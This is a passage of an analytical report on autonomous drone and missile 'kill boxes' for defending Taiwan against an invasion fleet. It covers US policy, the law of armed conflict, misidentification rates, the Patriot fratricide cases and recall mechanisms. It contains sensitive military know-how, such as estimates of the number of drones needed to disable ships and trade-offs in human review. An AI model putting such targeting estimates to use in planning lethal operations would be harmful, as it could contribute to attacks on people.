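The same drone could therefore belong in either category, depending on what the commander meant it to hit. Just Security gives the example of a swarm sent against a formation of tanks that scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear under the directive whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one. The CNAS plan would raise the same question almost at once, because Pettyjohn and Campbell expect the opening underwater attacks to scatter the fleet's formations. The flotilla an officer selected might have broken up by the time the aerial drones reached it.

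The directive allows autonomous weapons if three senior officials approve them before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or saturating attacks are exempt, which covers the usual role of Aegis and Patriot. The exemption probably does not cover a kill box 60 km out to sea, because it is too far away to count as local defence and nobody can supervise it once jamming cuts the link.

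The directive also requires a weapon to finish its engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. If jamming cuts off contact with the operator, it must break off. A kill-box drone with a time limit and a geographic boundary could in principle meet this rule.

Designers can also build more autonomy into a weapon than its users allow. Taiwan is buying the Altius-700M from the American company Anduril. According to Just Security, an Altius can find and track targets by itself, but in 2023 Anduril's chief executive described an operator making the final decision on each engagement. Taiwan would need a link to the drones to operate them this way in the outer layer.

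### Changes to American policy in 2026

On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that orders an updated version of the directive, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* gives the deadline as 90 days, which ran out in early September. No new version appeared to be public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

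Sources disagree on whether the directive's central requirement, human judgement, still applies. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued in March that a Pentagon memo on AI in January had "apparently removed" it. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) still treated it as established policy that summer. Liang's reading seems safer, since the president would have had less reason to order a rewrite of the directive if the memo had already replaced it. But the memo does show that policy is moving towards fewer limits on military AI. It directed the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and the Pentagon then took coercive action against Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

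In June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to write the human-judgement standard into law. Liang reports that the committee's draft would also require ways to supervise a weapon, intervene and terminate an attack, and records of how the weapon selected targets. American forces could use a kill-box drone in the outer layer if a timer were enough to meet the termination requirement, but they could hardly do so if the means of termination had to work under jamming. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon.

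An amendment published by the House Armed Services Committee (2026) in May sounds stricter. It would have allowed service members to operate a weapon only with "human approval of the decision to operate" it. An order to launch 100 drones into a kill box would arguably satisfy that wording, because a human must approve operating the weapon but need not approve each target.

### What the law counts as one attack

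The law of armed conflict does not set how many strikes one approval can cover. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". That could describe a whole raid or one drone hitting one ship.

The question matters because the main duties apply to each attack. The people who plan or decide on it must do everything feasible to check that the targets are military. They must also try to limit harm to civilians, and must call the attack off if the expected harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that it would judge that advantage from the attack as a whole, and several other states made similar declarations.

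On a broad reading, opening a kill box is one attack, and the commander makes the legal judgement once. On a narrow reading, each strike on a ship the weapons select is a separate attack that needs its own judgement. The broad reading is convincing for a raid that reaches a known fleet half an hour after it is authorised, because the commander can estimate what the weapons will meet. It is much weaker for permission that lasts a day and covers raids nobody has planned yet, because the commander would have no sound basis for estimating the harm.

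A commander relying on the broad reading has to know more than that there are warships in the area. The commander also has to know what other traffic is there, what the seeker can tell apart, how often it fails, and what the weapon does if it finds nothing.

The law of naval warfare helps the defender in one respect, because an enemy warship is a lawful target wherever it is. The commander does not have to establish what each one is doing. The San Remo Manual, a restatement of that law completed by lawyers and naval officers in 1994, also treats merchant ships sailing in convoy with enemy warships as lawful targets. A requisitioned ferry in the middle of the invasion fleet is therefore much easier to judge than the same ferry alone. A raid on a located group is also easier to justify legally than a search for ferries across a large area, even though an order to search only for ferries sounds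 more selective.

But some ships in the fleet would remain protected. China would probably bring hospital ships, which no one may attack as long as they keep to their medical role. A crew that has clearly surrendered is also protected. A radar seeker cannot recognise a hospital ship or a surrender.

Permission to attack any vessel in an area has led to unlawful attacks before. Germany, Britain and the United States all sank ships without warning in declared zones during the Second World War. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the law by ordering attacks on neutral ships in such zones, but did not base his sentence on this, partly because the Allies had fought in a similar way. Under the San Remo Manual, declaring a zone does not release a state from its other duties.

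Pettyjohn and Campbell describe their plan as "unrestricted strikes on any ship approaching Taiwan", which, taken literally, goes further than the law allows. The plan could probably stay within the law if commanders opened kill boxes only briefly and only around the located fleet. Pettyjohn and Campbell put more weight on saturating the fleet than on either limit.

### The Red Cross limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed rules that would make some of these limits explicit. Its 2021 position calls for banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, and those that target human beings. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of use. They could operate only where civilians were absent, and a person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

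Most of this is compatible with stopping an invasion fleet. Taiwan could limit the targets to warships, landing ships and vessels in convoy with them, if its seekers could distinguish these from other ships or if it attacked only the fleet it had located. It could also set the area and duration of the attack before launch.

Limiting the number of weapons each approval can cover would also add little work. Suppose the limit were 150, the size of the CNAS raid. Even the 4,000 drones needed to disable 100 ships with drones alone would require only 27 approvals, or about 19 an hour over 1.4 hours. If each approval took 15 minutes, five people could handle them. The limit would also give a commander regular chances to stop.

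Supervision is a harder requirement to meet. If a person must be able to switch off a weapon during its flight, the outer layer cannot comply when its links fail. A timer cannot react to a hospital ship that sails into the area after launch, though Taiwan could argue that a short timer serves the same purpose as an off switch.

The proposed ban on targeting people would matter most at the beach. It would not cover an autonomous drone that attacks a landing craft, because the target is an object, even though soldiers are aboard. It would prohibit a ground robot from selecting soldiers as targets for its machine gun. Pettyjohn and Campbell include armed ground robots in the last layer, so a person would have to choose their targets.

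### Whether a person makes the final decision

The Belfer Center makes the strongest case for going further, arguing for weapons that apply the law themselves because jamming would cut them off from people. It proposes that targeting specialists, military lawyers and engineers build the law into the software. It accepts that these models would be too complex for anyone to explain how they reach decisions, and asks instead for accuracy and records that investigators can trace.

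Nobody can approve a target over a dead link, but it doesn't follow that the software must interpret the law. According to the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, legal duties fall on people, not weapons. A commander can meet those duties by sending a simple weapon into a place where nearly everything it could find is a lawful target. The weapon needs legal judgement of its own only if the commander sends it somewhere with more people or objects that it may not lawfully attack.

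The Belfer paper identifies a blockade as one such place. It predicts that Washington would limit autonomous weapons to jobs such as gathering intelligence and laying advanced mines, because merchant traffic would still be around and leaders would be anxious to avoid escalation.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign against Iran, promised in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision. He was speaking about American forces in the Middle East, and the promise does not bind Taiwan. But it is a useful standard for testing the CNAS plan, because many people would want the same promise about any such weapon.

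The FPV drones near the beach meet the promise, because a pilot picks each landing craft. The outer layer does not meet it in the ordinary sense of the words, because a person there chooses only an area of sea. It would do so only if drawing the kill box counted as the final decision, and by that standard a person also makes the final decision in a minefield. An American commander could follow Directive 3000.09 and still break the promise.

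Campaigners want a rule that closes this gap. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists legal, ethical, accountability and security concerns about weapons that select targets without human intervention. Accountability is a real problem when the fleet is scattered, because no one, including the officer who approved the raid, chose the ship that was hit. But a commander who set the area, the time and the number of weapons has made decisions that a court could examine. The accountability objection is stronger against the Belfer proposal, in which software would make more of the legal judgements. The ethical objection seems weakest when the target is a warship sailing with an invasion fleet, and strongest when weapons seek out people on land.

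### Taiwan's position and the 2026 talks

Taiwan does not appear to have published a policy on how much human control its autonomous weapons need. Pettyjohn and Campbell find that its armed forces lack clear doctrine for asymmetric defence in general, so the gap may extend beyond autonomous weapons. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations or a party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. A new agreement under that treaty would not bind Taiwan directly, though allies that supply its weapons might insist on similar terms.

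Those talks made limited progress in 2026. In September, 128 countries agreed on a text, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. Human Rights Watch called the experts' final report significantly watered down. Even then, some states accepted it with reservations. Turkey said the text was a technical reference and did not reflect settled customary law, according to a United Nations transcript. On 18 November, during the next round, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act at once to preserve meaningful human control.

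Three days later the conference agreed to develop new rules within two years, but left open whether they would be binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to a Reuters report carried in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. So no new international limit on kill boxes is likely before late 2028, and the major military powers might not accept one even then.

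In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI more widely in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, published that month, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

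Even a written version of that sentence might not restrict the CNAS plan, because an officer who opens a kill box is involved in a military decision. China's earlier proposals in Geneva were also narrow. Its 2018 paper described the weapons it wanted to restrict as, among other things, impossible to stop once started and able to learn beyond human expectations. A drone with a simple radar seeker and a one-hour timer would not fit that description.

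## Mistaken attacks when one approval covers many engagements

A commander who opens a kill box accepts in advance whatever mistakes the weapons make inside it. They could hit a neutral merchant ship that has not left in time, or a fishing boat that looks much like the militia boats travelling with the fleet. They could also hit friendly vessels, such as Taiwan's own drone boats or a visiting warship. Foreign navies had made a dozen trips through the strait in 2025 by early December, according to Marine Link (2025). If each trip took 13 hours, a foreign warship was in the strait about 2% of the time.

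Hospital ships, rescue boats and crews trying to surrender are a different problem, because their numbers grow as the attack succeeds. If one raid disables ten ships, people take to lifeboats and other vessels come to pick them up. The next raid in the same area will then encounter more people it must not attack.

### How many neutral ships would be there

About 1,200 trading ships crossed the Taiwan Strait each week in 2023, or about seven an hour, according to *Ship crossings through global maritime passages* (2024), from Britain's Office for National Statistics. If the strait is about 370 km long and ships travel at 15 knots, roughly 95 are in it at any moment, and about 26 are in any 100 km stretch. The 20 neutral ships assumed in the earlier target counts are therefore close to the normal traffic around a fleet spread over 80 km. None of these figures includes fishing boats.

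The Belfer Center argues that an invasion would leave few bystanders, because shipping companies would reroute as tension rose. Shipping during the war with Iran supports this. S&P Global's *Hormuz Strait traffic tapers amid war as tankers await passage* (2026) counted 91 ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz on 28 February and four on 8 March. Argus Media, citing a maritime security centre, reported that tanker crossings fell by 94% within two days and cargo ship crossings from 98 to 18.

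Many of the ships that stopped crossing the Strait of Hormuz had no other way out of the Gulf. Matteucci (2026) reported in *Six months into Iran war, Hormuz traffic way down, sailors stranded* that some 500 ships and 6,000 sailors were still stuck there in August. The Taiwan Strait is open at both ends, so it should empty more completely. Funaiole, Hart and colleagues note in *How Much Trade Transits the Taiwan Strait?* that a ship sailing from Singapore to South Korea could pass east of Taiwan without adding much distance. A ship in the middle of the strait could leave in under seven hours.

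Shippers also respond quickly to a clear warning. About 240 commercial ships a day normally used the areas that China closed for its August 2022 exercises. Maritime Gateway's *China's military drills force over 200 vessels to reroute* reported that ships left the areas, except for a couple that ignored the warnings. gCaptain's *China Navy Drills Force Cargo Ships To Steer Clear Of Taiwan* reported about 15 vessels in the areas when the drills began. Scattered attacks reduce traffic more slowly. Traffic through the southern entrance to the Red Sea began to decline in December 2023 and had fallen by 59% by April 2024.

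The Belfer Center's argument is therefore convincing for foreign merchant ships but weaker for Chinese ones. Funaiole and colleagues found that over half of all voyages through the strait run between Chinese ports, and that China might order its own ships to keep sailing. Many could stay near the Chinese coast, beyond the reach of most of the weapons. But a passenger ferry that strayed further out would look just like one requisitioned for the invasion.

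Fishing boats are harder still. CSIS's *Signals in the Swarm* started with 12,000 vessels near Taiwan on days when drills were likely, and narrowed them to 315 Chinese-flagged fishing vessels. It classed 128 of those as likely to be working for the Chinese state. The analysts had records of where the boats had been, which a drone that sees a boat for a minute does not have.

A commander may not know how many ships are left. Matteucci reports that the tracking company Kpler could not confirm the routes of two thirds of the ships that crossed Hormuz after 8 July, compared with under 1% before the war. Some had switched off their transponders. If the same share were missing from a commander's screen, a commander who saw ten ships would be missing another 20.

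Ships' broadcasts about themselves are also weak evidence. Insurance Journal (2026) described a bulk carrier that signalled "CHINA OWNER" as it left Hormuz, in the hope of safe passage. Off Taiwan, the same signal could draw an attack, and a ferry full of troops could easily broadcast a Panamanian name.

### Four wrongful attacks from 4,000 drones

The number of mistakes follows from a short formula:

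*Wrongful attacks = weapons × share that meet a neutral ship × share of those ships misidentified*

Suppose Taiwan launches 4,000 drones and each finds one ship. If 5% of them find a neutral ship, there are 200 such encounters. If the software mistakes 2% of those ships for targets, the drones attack four neutral ships. A reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes reduces that to 0.8, or about one. All these numbers are illustrative, and the table varies two of them. The rows in which 0.5% of drones find a neutral ship assume that nine tenths of the neutral ships have left, roughly as in Hormuz.

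| Drones and traffic | Meet a neutral ship | Misidentified | Wrongful attacks | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones that recognise ships, normal traffic | 5% | 2% | 4 | 0.8 |
| Drones that recognise ships, strait mostly clear | 0.5% | 2% | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Drones that attack any ship, normal traffic | 5% | 100% | 200 | 40 |
| Drones that attack any ship, strait mostly clear | 0.5% | 100% | 20 | 4 |

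The last two rows are closer to the CNAS plan for the outer layer, though a 2% error rate would require a more capable drone than that plan calls for. Review also requires a working link, which the outer layer may not have, so the "after review" column may not apply there. Without review, there would still be 20 wrongful attacks in a mostly clear strait. One drone would probably not sink a merchant ship, but it could kill people on the bridge.

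### When the same mistake repeats

If each drone's mistakes were independent of the others', the actual number of mistaken attacks would be somewhere near the average of four, and the chance of ten or more would be under 1%.

But 200 encounters with 20 neutral ships means ten drones per ship. If all ten run the same software and have the same view of the hull, they will probably classify the ship the same way. Suppose the software misjudges 2% of neutral ships, and all ten drones make the same error each time. The average is still four wrongful attacks, but there is a 67% chance of none and a 33% chance that ten drones attack at least one neutral ship.

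A fault that affects every ship is worse. Software might work perfectly unless it has one particular flaw, which would make it label every neutral ship a landing ship. If the chance of that flaw is one in 50, the average is again four, but the actual result is either zero or 200.

Deception works in the same way. A reflector that fools one radar seeker will fool every seeker of that model. The PLA might also unlawfully disguise a transport as a hospital ship, and Taiwan might then stop trusting the markings on real hospital ships. Using a mix of weapons with different seekers would limit the damage from either a flaw or a trick.

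The reviewer's 80% catch rate may also fall when there is a shared error, because the reviewer may be looking at the same false label. If it fell to 10%, the reviewer would approve 180 of the 200 wrongful attacks.

Even without targeting software, people can make one mistake that affects several engagements. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy jets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea, destroying one, and targeted a third. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship's data link had been down for about three hours earlier that day, its equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks, and observers aboard believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, which put all three jets in danger. US Fleet Forces Command listed a "lack of forceful backup" among the causes, meaning the crew did too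 little to challenge the mistake.

### How well software recognises ships

An error rate of 2% may be optimistic. *A Survey on SAR ship classification using Deep Learning* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on classifying ships in radar images, mostly from satellites. One system was right 84% of the time when sorting ships into cargo ships, tankers, tugs and others. Another, trained on few examples, was right 81% of the time with six civilian types. A third, using sharper images at 3 m per pixel, scored 94% on a measure that combines missed and false identifications.

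If 16% of the 200 neutral encounters ended in an attack, there would be 32 wrongful attacks instead of four. That is probably too pessimistic, because mistaking a tanker for a cargo ship harms nobody, and a warship looks less like either. A drone also gets much closer than a satellite, though its radar is smaller and cheaper.

Awais and colleagues warn that overall accuracy can mislead when one type of ship is far more common than the rest. The strait is an extreme case. If 95% of encounters are with PLA vessels, software that labels every ship a target is 95% accurate, but drones relying on it would attack every neutral ship they met. Taiwan would need to know the error rate on neutral ships alone.

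The shortage of pictures is a serious obstacle for cameras. A widely used public collection described in *Balanced Hierarchical Contrastive Learning with Decoupled Queries for Fine-grained Object Detection* (2025) has 3,435 images for 41 specific types of ship. It uses labels such as "Other Ship" where the picture is too coarse to tell the type. *Beyond Open Vocabulary* (2026) lists the classes in another collection, whose amphibious ships include the American Wasp, San Antonio and Tarawa classes. These pictures also show ships from above, while a low-flying drone sees the side of the hull.

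Armed forces have better pictures than the public does, but the Belfer Center thinks even intelligence from PLA exercises is too limited to train weapons for a large war. Developers can fill the gap with artificial images, but any flaw in those images could carry over into the software and so into every drone that uses it.

### What went wrong with Patriot in 2003

A weapon can work well against the enemy and still kill people on its own side. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, reported by the Los Angeles Times, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

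Investigators found that the Tornado's system for identifying itself as friendly had failed. The British inquiry also blamed the "wide classification criteria" that Patriot used to identify missiles that home in on radars, according to The Register (2004). The software classified the aircraft as one of those missiles. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported the American finding that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures.

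The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, looked at all three incidents and found that the identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war. Patriot units also had little information from other radars and aircraft, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot ran largely automatically, and the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

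That design suited a heavy missile attack, which did not come. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles it faced, eight successfully and one probably so. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. The board estimated that, with 60 Patriot units operating, there were millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, so even a very rare failure could be fatal. It recommended giving operators more control.

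In the middle case for the strait, the ratio is reversed, with 180 PLA vessels and 20 neutral ships before the landing craft launch. A drone that attacks at random there will usually hit a lawful target. The Patriot cases more closely resemble the weeks before an invasion, when nearly every ship in the strait is a bystander.

### When a second look helps

A careful reviewer will sometimes stop a lawful attack, so the table assumes that a reviewer rejects 5% of valid attacks as well as catching 80% of wrongful ones. As before, it takes 40 drones to disable a ship and ten to stop a landing craft. At the beach, the table assumes that 1% of the drones meet a neutral boat and that the pilots misidentify 2% of those boats.

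| Attack under review | Wrongful attacks avoided | PLA vessels let through |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 drones that recognise ships | 3 | 5 ships |
| 4,000 drones that attack any ship | 160 | 5 ships |
| 200 FPV drones against one landing wave | 0.03 | 1 landing craft |

At the beach, a second reviewer would have to check about 31 waves to prevent one wrongful attack, and would let about 31 landing craft through while doing so. If each craft carried a third of a ship's load of 500 soldiers, around 5,000 more soldiers would get ashore. This doesn't count the time each pilot would lose waiting for an answer. The pilot has already looked at the boat, so a second person watching the same video would mostly add delay.

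In the outer layer, having a person review each attack by drones that target any ship would clearly be worth losing five chances to disable a ship, but the links to the drones may be down. The defence can get some of the same benefit if a person checks which ships are in the area before launch.

A reviewer is most useful when they have information the weapon doesn't. A spotter with a telescope may see a red cross, and an officer with an hour of radar tracks may know that a ferry came from Japan. A reviewer who sees only the drone's picture and label, and who tends to accept what the computer suggests, will let few landing craft through but also catch few mistakes.

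### Opening the area by mistake

The worst error would be to open a kill box when no invasion was under way. If Taiwan sent 4,000 drones into the strait during an exercise, all 4,000 attacks would be wrong, compared with four from misidentification. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving that order by mistake adds four to the expected number of wrongful attacks. Better ship recognition would not reduce this risk, because a drone that correctly identified a Chinese landing ship would still be attacking it in peacetime.

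China's exercises create many chances for such a mistake. In December 2025 Taiwan detected 28 Chinese naval and coast guard ships and 89 aircraft on the first day of one drill, according to the Taiwan Security Monitor. Janes found that the coast guard ships came closer to the island than ever before and practised checking and expelling vessels. In June 2026 Chinese law enforcement ships circled Taiwan and "inspected" 198 passing vessels, according to Chinese state media reports cited in gCaptain's *China mounts fresh campaign to encircle Taiwan with patrols*.

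The strait may be full of merchant ships at such times. On the first day of a large exercise in May 2024, 183 cargo-carrying ships passed through, compared with a daily average of 193 that month, according to *China military drills around Taiwan test shipping's nerves* (Lloyd's List, 2024). Some observers told Lloyd's List that China wants to make exercises harder to tell from real attacks. China has also told merchant ships to keep away from live-fire drills, so an empty strait would not prove that an invasion had begun.

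A blockade would be even harder to interpret. The Belfer Center warns that China could turn one into an invasion with less warning than usual, because much of its navy would already be at sea. A feint would exploit the same uncertainty. If China sent out a fleet before any war had begun, planning to turn it back, a nervous defender might attack it, starting the war and using up Harpoons that could not be replaced. Attacking the same feint during a war would waste weapons but would not be wrongful.

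Commanders could guard against most of this by not opening a kill box until Chinese missiles had hit Taiwan. The bombardment that Pettyjohn and Campbell expect would come before the crossing, so waiting for it should cause little delay. The rule would fail if China tried a surprise landing without a bombardment, but landing against intact defences would be much riskier for the PLA.

### Calling the weapons back

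A mistaken attack can be corrected only after someone notices the mistake. In the Gettysburg case, the officer responsible gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. In five minutes an attack drone flies 15 km, but a Harpoon flies about 70 km, nearly as far as the outer edge of the defence.

A recall order must also reach the drones. If jamming blocks the links to half of a raid of 100 drones, 50 will continue attacking after the order is sent. Designers could instead make each drone abandon its attack unless it keeps receiving a signal to continue. But the same jamming would then stop half the drones in a real invasion, and Taiwan would need 80 drones to disable a ship instead of 40. A drone that stops receiving signals cannot distinguish jamming from a decision by headquarters to call off the attack, so any rule for lost contact will be wrong in one of those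 cases.

A timer avoids the problem, but it has to be short. If a drone with a 300 km range had to dive into the sea 40 minutes after launch, it would have 13 minutes to search at the outer edge of the defence instead of 73. That should still be enough to find a large fleet whose course the defenders know, and it leaves far less time to come across anything else. The timer would not protect a neutral ship that the drone came across in the first few minutes of its search.

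Weapons that wait on the seabed need timers even more. If Taiwan laid 1,000 such weapons and 1% failed to switch themselves off, ten would stay live after the war. Merchant ships would have to avoid the whole area until all ten were found. Matteucci reports that Iran has warned of a 1,400-square-kilometre danger zone in Hormuz where mines may be present, and that ships have been passing north or south of it.

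Weapons are easiest to call back while they are still on their trucks. If Taiwan launches one raid of 150 weapons and checks the result before launching the next, a mistaken order causes at most 150 wrongful attacks instead of 4,000. Taiwan can stop the remaining launches over a telephone cable to the launchers, which the PLA cannot jam from a ship.
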